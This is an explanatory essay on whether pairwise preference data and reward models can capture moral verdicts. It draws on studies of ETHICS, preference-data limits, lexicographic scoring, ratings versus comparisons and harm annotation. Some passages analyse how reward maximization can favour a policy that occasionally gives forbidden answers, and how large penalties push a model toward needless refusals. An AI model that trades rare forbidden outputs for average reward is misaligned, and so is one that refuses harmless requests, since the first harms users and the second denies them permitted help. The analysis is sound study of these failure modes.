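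NVIDIA builds such pairs from scratch. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes pairing a safe response with an unsafe one for harmful prompts, and a safe response with a needless refusal for harmless prompts. Filters check that the chosen response is safe, so its verdict can be inferred from how the pair was made. The rejected response may be dangerous or merely overcautious, and the reward model receives the same label in both cases.

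### What happened when researchers converted ETHICS

Safety labels only roughly stand in for moral verdicts, but Ghazaryan and Dönmez worked with moral judgments directly. Their study shows how much the details of a conversion can matter. They turned 38,570 examples from ETHICS into 24,920 pairs. Depending on the subset, a pair might contrast a reasonable excuse with an unreasonable one, or a character trait that fits a description with one that doesn't. They also made 1,000 pairs from Moral Stories, each contrasting an action that follows a social norm with one that breaks it. For these pairs, they gave the reward models the situation and the person's intention but not the norm.

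On ETHICS as a whole, the five models studied closely preferred the right item in 70.3 to 75.1 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Accuracy varied widely by category: 93 to 98 percent on virtue, 48 to 72 percent on everyday moral judgments (which ETHICS calls "commonsense"), and 42 to 56 percent on utilitarianism.

About half of the commonsense pairs joined unrelated texts because Ghazaryan and Dönmez had paired neighboring dataset rows that had opposite labels. This works for the short items, which come in groups of near-duplicates that differ in a morally important detail, but the long items are separate Reddit posts. Correcting the pairs lowered the score of INF-ORM-70B, which ranks highest of the five models on a standard benchmark, from 48.1 to 39.4 percent.

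Rewording the prompt raised INF-ORM-70B's score to 99.6 percent on the same pairs. The original prompt asked whether the following action was morally acceptable, and the reward model then scored a description of an action as if it were the reply. Neither description in a pair answers that question, so it is hard to say which would be the better reply. The researchers' new prompt asked for a description of a morally acceptable action, and all five models scored at least 95.9 percent with it.

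The items in the utilitarianism subset were already comparisons between a more pleasant situation and a less pleasant one, so conversion had no verdicts to remove. INF-ORM-70B still scored only 41.7 percent on the standard test set, and a better prompt raised this to 69.3 percent. The low scores are therefore not evidence that conversion destroyed the moral content. The study measures how the format of an evaluation affects the result. It doesn't isolate what a reward model loses by learning from pairs, because the reward models had finished training before anyone converted the labels. Measuring that loss would require training one model on the original verdicts and another on pairs made from them, then testing both on single actions.

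One of the study's results comes a little closer to that test. The long Reddit posts don't come in natural pairs, so Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored each one separately and measured how often a random acceptable post outscored a random unacceptable one. In the standard test set, this happened only 58 to 66 percent of the time, even with the better prompt, so no cutoff on these scores could sort the posts reliably. But the posts are long and difficult, and the study reports this measure only for them, so the low rates may be due to the posts rather than to pairwise training.

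### A limit on perfect preference data

Losing this information makes it harder to reject responses or judge them individually. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove that it can also lead training to the wrong behavior, even if annotators never make mistakes and developers can collect unlimited comparisons.

Their simplest example has three queries and three strategies for answering them, here called X, Y and Z. The model cannot tell the queries apart, so it must use one strategy for all three. The table gives values that fit the example, and its last row shows a variation.

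| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Z, if always good | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Z, if always poor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

On queries 1 and 2, a perfect annotator ranks X first, Z second and Y third. On query 3, the order is Y, Z, X. These rankings are the same whether Z is worth 0.9 or 0.1 on every query, although Z is the best strategy overall at 0.9 and the worst at 0.1. No algorithm given only the rankings can identify the best strategy in both cases.

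Zhao and colleagues draw on earlier work showing that standard reward-model training behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that here gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. X gets 4 points, Z gets 3 and Y gets 2, so training favors X, which is a mistake if Z is always good. Voting theorists call Z a compromise candidate because it never comes first but does well in every ranking.

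The general theorem says that the problem exists for every pretrained model and every method of learning from noiseless preferences. There is always some objective on which the trained model does worse than the best available one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. It relies on several assumptions:

- Training doesn't teach the model new strategies. It only changes which of its existing strategies the model uses for which queries.
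- There are far more possible queries than strategies or internal states, so the model cannot treat every query individually. If it could, it would use X on the first two queries and Y on the third, and rankings would be enough.
- Every response has a numerical value, and values on different queries can be added together.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies a related loss that arises when users have different preferences. In Zhao and colleagues' version, queries take the place of users as the "voters", so the loss remains even if everyone agrees.

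Noise in annotators' choices can help developers, so assuming noiseless preferences does not necessarily favor them. If annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, they would choose X over Z on query 1 about 52 percent of the time if Z was worth 0.9, and 71 percent if it was worth 0.1. With enough repeated choices, developers could tell which value was correct. Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can verify that annotators' errors follow this pattern, and they show that a small change to it brings the impossibility back. If the chance of choosing a response is instead its value divided by the sum of the two values, doubling both values does not change the chance, so developers cannot tell from the choices whether a query involves high or low stakes. In clear moral cases, annotators may make no errors, which would leave no noise to learn from.

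How much of this applies to moral data depends on the verdicts. If only acceptability matters and annotators can report ties, the theorem's problem disappears. Comparisons then reveal every verdict except on queries where all the strategies tie, and those queries cannot affect which strategy is best because they raise or lower every strategy equally. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest telling annotators to call a tie unless one response is significantly better, though they warn that this works only where such coarse judgments are enough.

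Pairs also lose information when annotators must pick a winner or when verdicts have a third category. Suppose X's answers are admirable on the first two queries and forbidden on the third, while Z's are acceptable on all three. X beats Z on two queries out of three, even with ties allowed, because a step from acceptable to admirable counts the same as a step from forbidden to acceptable. Preference data can therefore favor conduct that is usually admirable and occasionally forbidden over conduct that is always acceptable, a difference the original verdicts would show. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that a small number of absolute judgments keeps the loss below a fixed factor. The number needed grows only with the squared logarithm of the number of strategies.

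The theorem guarantees only that a bad case exists, and Zhao and colleagues' experiment concerned reasoning problems, so neither shows that preference training usually goes wrong on moral questions. Zhao and colleagues think that safety training suffers less than training in reasoning. In their experiment, Gemini 2.0 Pro stood in for a human annotator and chose between two correct answers to each of 50 questions. Only one answer in each pair backtracked to check its steps. Gemini usually preferred the answer without backtracking, although Zhao and colleagues argue that backtracking is useful overall.

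The theorem also measures a model by its average value across queries, so enough admirable answers can make up for a forbidden one. Someone who believes that a threat against an old woman is forbidden, however well the chatbot behaves elsewhere, would reject that standard.

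## Can a single score represent a prohibition or a threshold?

A reward model gives each response a single score, which has to represent the view that a threat against the aunt is forbidden, however well the chatbot behaves elsewhere. Whether one number is enough depends on how we interpret that view. On one reading, we add up every consideration on a single scale, and a response is forbidden if its total falls below a cut-off. On a stricter reading, a threat is forbidden whatever else the letter achieves. Someone might also think the verdict on a letter depends on what else the chatbot could have written.

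On the cut-off view, a response x is permissible when its moral quality r(x) is at least the cut-off t, and forbidden otherwise, so a single score can represent the view. A developer can't determine t from pairwise data alone, but can estimate it from enough known verdicts. Holders of the view may dislike that it lets merits make up for faults. Suppose the cut-off is 0, a threat lowers a letter's score by 5 points, and finding the aunt a free lawyer adds 6. A letter that does both scores 1 and is permissible. Anyone who thinks the threat still makes the letter forbidden needs a different structure.

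### Ranking responses under a prohibition

A prohibition that no benefit outweighs orders responses the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. In this lexicographic ordering, the verdict comes first, and benefit matters only between two responses with the same verdict.

It may seem that no ordinary score could do this, since a large enough benefit would overtake any fixed penalty. But the score can compress the benefits. Let b be a response's benefit, which starts at zero and has no upper limit, and let v be 1 if the response is forbidden and 0 if it isn't. Then the score

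r(x) = b / (1 + b) − v

puts every permissible response at 0 or above and every forbidden one below 0. A useless but honest letter scores 0, while a threat with a benefit of a million scores about −0.000001. The ranking is exactly what the prohibition requires.

A single score cannot represent a ranking in which wrongness varies continuously and the smallest difference in wrongness takes priority over any benefit. Suppose there is one useless response and one useful response at each degree of wrongness. The useful one must score higher, which leaves an interval between the two scores. Intervals for different degrees of wrongness cannot overlap, because a less wrong response must always score above a more wrong one. Each interval therefore contains a fraction that no other interval contains, which would require at least as many fractions as there are points on a continuous line, but there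 are fewer.

This impossibility does not arise for language models, because a response is a finite string of characters and all possible responses could in principle be listed in a numbered sequence. A single score can represent any consistent ranking of that list. One such score gives each response the sum of 1/2ᵏ over every k for which the k-th response on the list ranks below it. A single score can therefore rank a language model's responses under an absolute prohibition, however finely wrongness varies.

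### Averages reopen the trade

Reinforcement learning, however, maximizes an average score. Suppose an acceptable answer scores 0 and a forbidden one scores −4.6, the Bradley-Terry gap for a 99 percent win rate. A bolder policy, or way of responding, gives an answer worth 1 nine times out of ten and a forbidden answer the tenth time. Its expected score is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4.6) = 0.44

Always giving the acceptable answer earns 0, so maximizing the score selects the bolder policy, which gives one user in ten a forbidden answer. This ignores the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Giving only the good answers would score even higher, but the model may be unable to predict which attempts will go wrong. The bolder policy scores higher than always giving the acceptable answer until about 18 percent of its answers are forbidden.

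More reliable annotators would widen the gap only slowly, because it grows with the logarithm of the odds that they choose the acceptable answer. If they chose it 99.9 percent of the time, the forbidden answer would score −6.9 and the bolder policy would still average 0.21. That policy would lose only if annotators preferred the acceptable answer by more than 8,100 to 1.

More seriously, these gaps reflect how consistently people choose, which need not match how much is morally at stake. Suppose annotators prefer a correctly spelled letter to the same letter with a spelling mistake 99 percent of the time. The mistake then lowers the score by 4.6 points, as much as giving the forbidden answer does. The model therefore predicts that annotators would split evenly between a misspelled honest letter and a correctly spelled threat, when they would surely reject the threat. Adding that comparison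 to the data would push the scores apart, but the model could not then fit all three win rates, just as it could not fit three moral categories.

A developer could instead set the penalty by hand. If a forbidden answer scores −100, the bolder policy averages −9.1 and loses. But under any finite penalty, the bolder policy still wins if its forbidden answers are rare enough. With a penalty of 100, the cutoff is just under 1 percent of answers.

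Raising the penalty further makes the system refuse requests that are almost certainly harmless. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 and a letter worth 1 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being forbidden. The letter's expected score is about −9, so the chatbot would score higher by refusing to write it. An infinite penalty is worse because it would give nearly every policy the same average score. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so the average would be minus infinity whether the policy threatened one user in a million or every other user.

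Ranking policies lexicographically, first by their chance of producing a forbidden answer and then by benefit only to break ties, would at least distinguish those two. But two policies almost never have exactly the same chance, so benefit would almost never affect the ranking.

The most workable form of an absolute prohibition is therefore a threshold on the probability that the model breaks it. A developer can impose this threshold as a separate constraint and maximize reward only among the policies that meet it. A threshold of one in a thousand rules out the bolder policy, however high its good answers score. Both the constraint and the hand-set penalty require someone to identify forbidden answers, which pairwise preferences don't do.

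### When the verdict depends on the menu

A rule whose verdicts depend on the available options is a problem for a single score even when no probabilities are involved. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) gives two reasons why the act of choosing can matter in itself. People may have to choose before they have finished judging, as an annotator does when facing options they cannot compare. People may also care about how a choice is made, including who makes it.

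Manners are a simple example of the second reason. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) uses a case of Sen's in which a dinner guest chooses a piece of cake and taking the largest piece would be greedy. If there are large, medium and small pieces, the guest may take the medium or the small one. If only the medium and small pieces are left, the guest may take only the small one. No ranking of the pieces gives both verdicts, since the first requires the medium piece to be at least as good as the small one, and the second requires it to be worse. A fixed cut-off also fails, because the medium piece becomes impermissible without changing.

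Under the choice axiom, adding an option never changes the odds between the options already there. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) proves that if choices among three or more options obey this axiom, the pairwise choices must have the Bradley-Terry form. Polite guests break the axiom, because they become more willing to take the medium piece when a larger one is added.

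Cousins and colleagues also show that using a single score rules out little by itself. If people's choices don't depend on the order in which they see two options, and the options can be listed, then some function of the difference between two scores reproduces those choices. This works even for rock, paper, scissors if rock scores 0, paper 1 and scissors 3, and the function returns a win for leads of 1 and 2 and a loss for a lead of 3. Such scores are useless as a measure of quality. The restrictions on which choices a model can represent therefore come from how it uses its scores.

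Describing the options more fully can preserve the ranking. Taking the medium piece when it is the largest on offer then counts as a different act from taking it when a larger one is there. Dietrich and List object that if the description includes the whole menu, no option occurs in two menus, so a ranking can fit any set of verdicts but only repeats them.

Their objection doesn't apply to adding only the feature that matters, such as whether a piece is the largest. But a reward model can use that feature only if it is in the input. The input is normally a prompt and one response, so the model can detect that a letter puts pressure on the aunt, but can only estimate whether a gentler letter would have worked. This limitation may matter little for a chatbot, which can write almost anything and so has much the same options each time. It matters more when a system has only a few possible actions,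 or when annotators judge each response against the others on their screen.

### Can every moral theory become a ranking?

Philosophers have debated a general version of this question, which is whether a ranking of outcomes can always reproduce a moral theory's verdicts. Consequentialism, in this debate, is the view that an act is right if and only if its outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative. To consequentialize a theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that yields the theory's verdicts under this rule. James Dreier's method is to count whatever the theory cares about as part of the outcome. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence, and if the prohibition is absolute, avoiding it takes lexical priority over everything else. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* lists Dreier and Douglas Portmore among those who think this works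 for any plausible theory, and Campbell Brown among those who deny that it works for every theory.

Brown (2011) proves in *Consequentialize This* that a theory fits such a ranking exactly when it meets three conditions. The first is that the theory must give everyone the same verdict on the same set of outcomes. Many people believe that nobody may kill one person even to stop someone else from killing two. This rule fails the condition because it requires each person to avoid killing anyone themselves, so two people choosing between the same outcomes can get opposite verdicts.

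A theory must also allow at least one option in every situation. An absolute ban on violating rights fails this requirement when every option violates some right.

Brown's remaining condition, dominance, requires that if one option is right and another is wrong when both are available, the second is never right when the first is available. One form of utilitarianism, Brown's example, violates dominance because it counts as right any option with at least 80 percent of the well-being of the best one available.

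| Option | Well-being | Verdict when the third option is worth 120 | Verdict when the third option is worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | Right | Right |
| Second | 80 | Wrong | Right |

The second option needs a well-being of 96 to pass in one case and only 80 in the other, because the cut-off is 80 percent of the highest well-being available. A score can describe this theory, since well-being is itself a score and the cut-off is calculated from it. But the rule that only a top-ranked option is right fails here.

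A plain ban on threats meets all three of Brown's conditions, at least if the same ban applies to everyone and a response without a threat is always available, so Brown's argument gives no reason to think that a ranking cannot express such a ban. But if every candidate response contains a threat, a ranking still places one of them first.

Someone might save the ranking by letting an option's value depend on the menu. Brown objects that many rankings would then fit the same verdicts, while consequentialism as he defines it requires exactly one. Nobody chooses between options from different menus, so moving all of one menu's options up or down relative to another's changes no verdict. A reward model's scores are underdetermined in the same way, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change how the responses to that prompt compare.

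The proof covers only the outcomes that acts actually produce, because Brown leaves probabilities aside for simplicity. So even if a prohibition passes the test, a policy that obeys it can still score lower than the bolder policy once training averages the scores.

Dietrich and List also object that a ranking doesn't explain its verdicts. If we say that A is permissible and C is impermissible because A is better, we still haven't said what makes A better. They propose describing a moral theory by specifying which properties of an option matter in each context and which sets of properties outweigh which others.

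One theory of rights requires minimizing violations. A stricter theory permits only options with no violations and doesn't rank the rest. Suppose that letter C, the veiled threat, violates one of the aunt's rights, and plan D, which involves lying to her and exploiting her confusion, violates two. On the first theory, C is better than D, and C would be permissible if these were the only options. On the strict theory, both are forbidden and neither ranks above the other, so an annotator who holds it and has to choose between them must use some other basis.

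### Is wrongness a matter of degree?

Scalar consequentialists would say that this discussion gives verdicts too much importance. Alastair Norcross, a leading defender of the view, holds that acts are better or worse than one another to varying degrees, and that no fundamental moral fact divides them into right and wrong. Pairwise preferences would then be closer to the moral facts than verdicts are. But as *Is Norcross Right about Right* points out, Norcross also offers an account on which claims that an act is right or wrong can be true. Scalar consequentialists also have special reason to distrust Bradley-Terry gaps, because how much better one act is than another matters so much in their view.

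Murder can be worse than lying even if both are simply wrong, so evidence that people rank wrongs doesn't show that they see a gradual transition from acceptable to wrong. In *Moral severity is represented as a domain general magnitude*, participants compared every pair of 20 moral violations and judged which was more severe. Their response times suggested that they treated severity as a graded quantity. But every item was a violation, so the experiment can't show how people treat the boundary between acceptable and wrong.

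Other evidence suggests that people resist grading wrongness when asked about it directly. In *Reluctance to Downplay*, Geiser, Silver and Small (2025) showed 593 American adults five pairs of crimes side by side. One crime in each pair was plainly worse, such as killing three people instead of one. When asked which crime was more morally wrong, participants answered that the two were equally wrong 77 percent of the time. When asked which was less wrong, they gave that answer 85 percent of the time. They distinguished between the crimes much more often when asked about punishment, choosing equal punishment 35 percent of the time when asked which crime deserved more and 60 percent when asked which deserved less.

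These results also show how much a Bradley-Terry gap can differ from moral weight. The table pools answers from all five pairs about which crime was more wrong or deserved more punishment. The last two columns give the gap if software drops the ties and if it splits them evenly between the two crimes.

| Question | Chose the worse crime | Chose the lesser crime | Gap without ties | Gap with ties split |
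|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more wrong? | 22.6% | 0.3% | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Which deserves more punishment? | 63.8% | 1.4% | 3.8 | 1.5 |

Without the ties, the gap is larger for wrongness, even though most answers to that question rated the crimes equally wrong. Hardly anyone reversed the order, and the model converts this consistency into a large difference.

Some answers of "equally wrong" may be a way of condemning both crimes, and so don't establish that people regard wrongness as all-or-nothing. Geiser and colleagues argue that people avoid calling one crime less bad than another because doing so might seem to make light of it. In a later experiment, switching from "more" to "less" had the largest effect on judgments about school shootings and sexual assault, and no clear effect on those about dented cars.

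Researchers also disagree about how to analyze such judgments. *Moral parochialism misunderstood* replies to Piazza and Sousa, who doubted that moral judgment is graded and wanted a choice between "wrong" and "not wrong" instead of a five-point scale. The disputed study examined whether people in seven societies judge wrongs less harshly when they are distant in time or place. When its researchers collapsed the five points into two categories and repeated the analysis, the pattern remained in the combined data and in six of the seven societies. Their conclusion evidently didn't depend much on the scale, but this doesn't tell us which scale matches how people think.

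The answer may also depend on the kind of wrong. Rottman and Young (2019) propose that people judge harms partly by their amount, but judge violations of purity by whether any occurred, so a trace seems almost as bad as a large dose. In their experiments, the amount clearly affected how wrong harms seemed, and had less effect for impure acts. A single score can represent both patterns by rising gradually with the amount of harm and jumping at the first trace of impurity.

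### Thresholds inside the score

Cousins and colleagues built a model that can learn such jumps from people's choices. Their data came from two earlier studies, with 15 and 40 participants, in which each person repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions included how many dependents each patient had, how many years of life the transplant would add, and how much they drank.

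The model first passes each fact about a patient through an editing rule, a learned function that may ignore the fact, level off or jump at a threshold. The rule for one fact can depend on another fact. The model then adds up the results for each patient and compares the totals, for example with the Bradley-Terry formula. The model learns a separate set of rules for each person.

One participant, P4, gave far more weight to the difference between no dependents and one than to the difference between one and two. This is close to a threshold rule based only on whether a patient has any dependents. P4 also gave weight to added years of life only when a patient had no dependents. A standard logistic model, which gives each additional dependent the same weight, missed both patterns.

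But the two-stage model predicted P4's choices only slightly better than the logistic model, with 78 percent accuracy against 76 percent. Its average accuracy across all participants was 90 percent in both studies, compared with 90 and 89 percent for the logistic model. A model can therefore predict choices well while badly misdescribing the reasoning behind them, and its accuracy on held-out pairs would hardly reveal the mistake.

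Cousins and colleagues also tested their method on simulated decision-makers. One gives a point to whichever patient would gain more years of life, however large the difference. No score for individual patients can reproduce this rule exactly. Suppose three patients would gain 5, 10 and 15 years. If each scores one point more than the one before, the first and last are two points apart, but the rule puts them one point apart. This is a small case of menu dependence, because the point a patient gets depends on the other patient in the pair.

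Cousins and colleagues describe their assumptions as an ideal that real choices sometimes violate, and they have not yet tested whether users understand and trust the learned rules. The kidney task is also a limited model of moral verdicts because participants always had to give the kidney to one of the two patients. Their choices can show a threshold in how they count dependents, but not the point at which they would refuse to choose either patient.

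## Are ratings a better measure of wrongness than comparisons?

If comparisons don't show where acts become unacceptable, an obvious remedy is to have people rate each act separately. Psychologists have argued over the two methods for about a century. One of the first attempts to measure values by paired comparison was about wrongdoing.

### Thurstone's scale of offenses

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone asked 266 students at the University of Chicago to compare 19 offenses, including vagrancy, forgery and homicide. Each offense was paired with every other, and the students underlined the more serious one in each of the 171 pairs. They had to underline one even if the two seemed equally serious or equally inoffensive.

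Suppose 90 percent of judges call offense A worse than B, and 55 percent call B worse than C. Thurstone reasoned that A and B must lie much further apart than B and C. To calculate these distances, he assumed that judgments of each offense scatter around an average in a bell curve. The perceived difference between two offenses then also follows a bell curve, and the share of judges who call A worse is the part of that curve above zero. In a normal distribution, 90 percent corresponds to 1.28 standard deviations and 55 percent to 0.13, so the first distance is about ten times the second. Thurstone placed each offense on the scale by combining its distances from all the others.

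The students judged all four sex offenses on the list more serious than any of the property offenses. Seduction scored 2.27 and forgery 1.56. From these scores and a separate estimate of how widely judgments of each offense varied, Thurstone predicted that 83 percent of students would call seduction worse, and 82 percent did. If he had assumed that judgments varied equally for every offense, as the Bradley-Terry model does, he would have predicted only 76 percent from the same two scores. Some of his other predictions missed by as much as 9 points.

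When students compared homicide and rape directly, 56 percent called homicide worse, but rape ranked as the worst offense once Thurstone took the other 17 offenses into account. He thought this discrepancy might just be unreliability, which is plausible, since samples from an evenly divided population would split at least that unevenly about one time in twenty.

Thurstone's scale had no natural zero, so he put zero at vagrancy, the offense judged least serious, and called this origin arbitrary. A student who thought vagrancy blameless and another who thought it a grave wrong could have given the same answers.

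### Looking for a zero

Thurstone's method is still in use, and its lack of a zero point is still a problem. *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, a meta-analysis, lists applications ranging from students' writing to cold-brew coffee, and notes that researchers most often fit the Bradley-Terry model to the results.

Finding a zero takes some further kind of judgment. In 1957, Thurstone and Lyle Jones used gifts, which people compared both singly and in pairs. Their key assumption was that two gifts together are worth the sum of their separate values. Suppose the comparisons give every option a score s equal to its true value plus an unknown constant c. Since the true values add up, the constant must be

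c = s(first gift) + s(second gift) − s(both gifts)

If the two gifts score 3 and 4 alone and 5 together, c is 2. Subtracting c gives true values of 1 and 2 for the separate gifts and 3 for the pair, where zero means receiving nothing. Shuford, Jones and Bock, in *A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons*, measured four birthday gifts against receiving nothing by having people choose between lotteries. Böckenholt (2004), in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*, describes three methods that may locate the zero and tests them by comparing nested statistical models, where the simpler model is a special case of the more complex one.

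Wrongs are harder to add up than gifts. Geiser and colleagues found that people often call two crimes equally wrong even when one is plainly worse. Suppose someone thinks that two killings are no more wrong than one. Each killing then has the same score as both together, so the formula makes c equal to that score and gives killing a value of zero. This would mean that killing is morally neutral, but the zero appears only because this person's judgments don't add up in the way the method requires.

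Even if a rating scale has a meaningful zero, that zero might not mark the line between permissible and wrong acts. Receiving nothing is a sensible neutral point for rating gifts, but an act can be slightly worse than doing nothing and still be permissible. For example, a chatbot that writes a rather tactless letter to the user's aunt has perhaps done worse than if it had written nothing, without doing anything forbidden.

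### What a comparison cancels

Annotators can rate a response without comparing it to another, but they use rating scales differently. Suppose two annotators rate the acceptability of the four responses about the will from 0 to 100.

| Response | Strict annotator | Lenient annotator |
|---|---|---|
| A, honest suggestion | 60 | 90 |
| B, honest letter | 40 | 70 |
| C, veiled threat | 10 | 40 |
| D, plan to deceive | 0 | 30 |

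The lenient annotator always gives 30 points more than the other. If a developer treats 50 as the cutoff, B is acceptable to one annotator and unacceptable to the other, yet both produce the same six preference pairs. An annotator's constant bias remains in each rating but cancels in a comparison, just as a constant added to every score for a prompt cancels in the Bradley-Terry model.

The same cancellation removes acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire proposes. *The Visual Analogue Scale for Rating, Ranking and Paired-Comparison (VAS-RRP)* gives this as a reason to prefer comparisons. Comparisons also stay the same if one annotator spreads scores widely and another bunches them together, since the order doesn't change. They don't remove a bias that affects some responses more than others, such as a preference for polite wording, which could favor the threat in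 C over a blunt but honest letter.

For moral judgments, the 30-point difference may not be a bias. The lenient annotator may agree with the strict one about B but tend to give higher numbers, or may think B is acceptable while the strict annotator thinks it is wrong. Ratings preserve the difference in both cases, whereas comparisons remove it, but we can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

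Ratings also drift. *Adaptive comparison matrix*, a paper on measuring perception, points out that people cannot know in advance what range of items they will see, so the standard behind their numbers can shift. An annotator who gives the first threat a 10 has little room left to rate something much worse. Showing everyone a reference item can help.

Research on validity tends to favor comparisons. *Is It All Relative?* reviews studies of social judgments, such as ratings of employees' performance, and finds that comparative ratings were more valid than absolute ones. This is good evidence that comparisons can measure who performs better than whom, but weaker evidence that they can measure who is competent.

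Ratings can also look more orderly than the judgments behind them. Tyumeneva, Sudorgina and colleagues (2022), in *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, had 247 students compare reasons for attending classes, with ties allowed, and then rate the same reasons from 1 to 5. The ratings contradicted the order from the comparisons in only 3.8 percent of cases. But rating totals of 15, 13 and 11 for three kinds of motive could come from a student with a complete ranking, one who could say only which motive came first, or one whose comparisons had no consistent order. In moral data, an annotator could likewise give neat ratings without being able to rank the responses.

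### How much can an uncalibrated rating tell us?

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves that ratings can contain useful information beyond the order in which each person ranks the items, even if we know nothing about how people use the scale. Many researchers have concluded that only the order is worth keeping in that situation. In the paper's simplest case, two reviewers each rate one of two items, assigned at random, so there are no comparisons to use. Each reviewer may distort the scale in any way, provided that they would give a better item a higher score.

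Always choosing the higher-rated item isn't guaranteed to beat a coin flip, and neither is any other fixed rule. A partly random rule is. It usually picks the higher-rated item, and does so more often when the gap is large. For a gap of g, one version picks that item with probability

(1 + g / (1 + g)) / 2

Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer scores the better item and the strict reviewer scores the worse one, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the rule is right 72 percent of the time. If they swap items, the better item gets 0.3 and the worse one 0.7, and the rule is right only 36 percent of the time. The average is 54 percent, which is better than chance because the gap is always larger when the better item has the higher score, however the reviewers distort the scale.

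So ratings contain information that rankings lack, though the gain here is only four percentage points. That information helps identify the better item, not whether either is acceptable. If reviewers can distort the scale in any way, a score of 0.7 could be above or below a given reviewer's threshold for acceptability. Wang and Shah also limit their argument to careful work such as peer review. They note that people doing quick online tasks may give scores that contradict their own rankings, and many annotators of AI responses work under similar conditions.

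### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

To compare the two methods fairly, researchers need ratings and comparisons of the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) collected both in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses, rated each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, and then marked which was better and by how much. They couldn't report a tie, but they could answer that neither response was valid.

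The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with annotators' preferences. But when the ratings were equal, annotators still preferred one response overall in 45.5 percent of cases. Five categories are evidently too coarse to capture every difference people notice. For moral verdicts, that coarseness may be useful, because two threats can both be forbidden even if one is more tactful.

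The team trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons. Its safety category tests whether a model correctly scores refusing or complying higher when a user asks for something unsafe.

| Training data | Overall score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 | 90.5 |
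| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 | 94.3 |

A final adjustment raised the combined model's overall score to 94.1. Ratings and preferences weighted by strength did about equally well. Preferences without strength, which are the usual training data, did worst, especially on safety. If moral labels behave like helpfulness labels, developers should expect ratings and weighted preferences to rank responses about equally well, and using both to help slightly. They should also collect each kind directly, because in early experiments, preferences calculated from ratings trained weaker Bradley-Terry models than preferences from annotators did.

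These results don't show whether ratings preserve the acceptability threshold, because RewardBench consists entirely of comparisons. The ratings weren't independent of comparison either, because annotators saw both responses, and people may judge an act differently when they see an alternative. The answer closest to a moral verdict was "neither response is valid", and the team excluded those answers from the preference data.

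The agreement figures also don't settle whether ratings or comparisons are more reliable. Agreement between annotators was 0.878 for the final preferences and 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the preferences scored only 0.489 until the team dropped outlying answers, pairs on which annotators differed widely, and pairs whose average preference was close to zero.

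### When pairing helps, in theory

A developer who already has ratings can train on them directly or on the differences between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyze this choice by splitting each rating into parts:

rating = f(prompt, response) + b(prompt) + noise

Here f is the part of the rating that the model can learn, and b is a shift shared by all responses to a prompt, which may be too irregular for the model to represent. If b is large, a model that fits each rating directly may distort its estimate of f to compensate. A model that fits the difference between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt avoids this problem because b cancels.

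However, differences omit some information that ratings contain. Suppose that a chatbot's sampled responses are all honest for most prompts and all threats for a few. No pair then contrasts an honest response with a threat, so the reward model can't learn from the differences how the two compare. It can learn this from the ratings, provided that annotators use the scale in the same way across prompts.

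Lee and colleagues found this trade-off in simulations. When b was zero, fitting the ratings directly worked better in every test where the pairs contained any useful contrasts. When such contrasts were rare, fitting differences overtook it as b grew. They also tested both methods on 1,000 prompts and responses from a small language model, using scores from three existing reward models in place of human ratings. With at least 64 scored responses per training prompt, fitting differences was better at picking good responses. With 512 responses per prompt, it reduced the average loss from imperfect choices by 9.7 to 24 percent, depending on the reward model.

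What this predicts for moral labels depends on where b comes from. If a different annotator handles each prompt, b may reflect how harshly that person rates, and pairing removes it. If several annotators rate different responses to the same prompt, their biases don't cancel, so pairing doesn't have this advantage. b may also reflect a real moral difference between prompts. Some requests are so malicious that any reply the chatbot is likely to write is unacceptable, and subtracting b then removes what a verdict should record.

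That isn't a loss under the theory, which measures a method only by how well it chooses among responses to one prompt. The theory also covers squared differences between numerical ratings, but Lee and colleagues leave the Bradley-Terry loss to future work.

### How stable are ratings of harm?

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27 percent of the variation in ratings. The annotators' own traits explained about 2 percent, or 7 percent when combinations of traits were included. For example, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. Li and colleagues treat such differences as evidence of diverse values, but the differences could also arise because people use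 the scale differently, and this design can't separate the two explanations.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many such answers don't express a settled view. It reanalyzes PluriHarms and PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses, and measures inconsistency in several ways.

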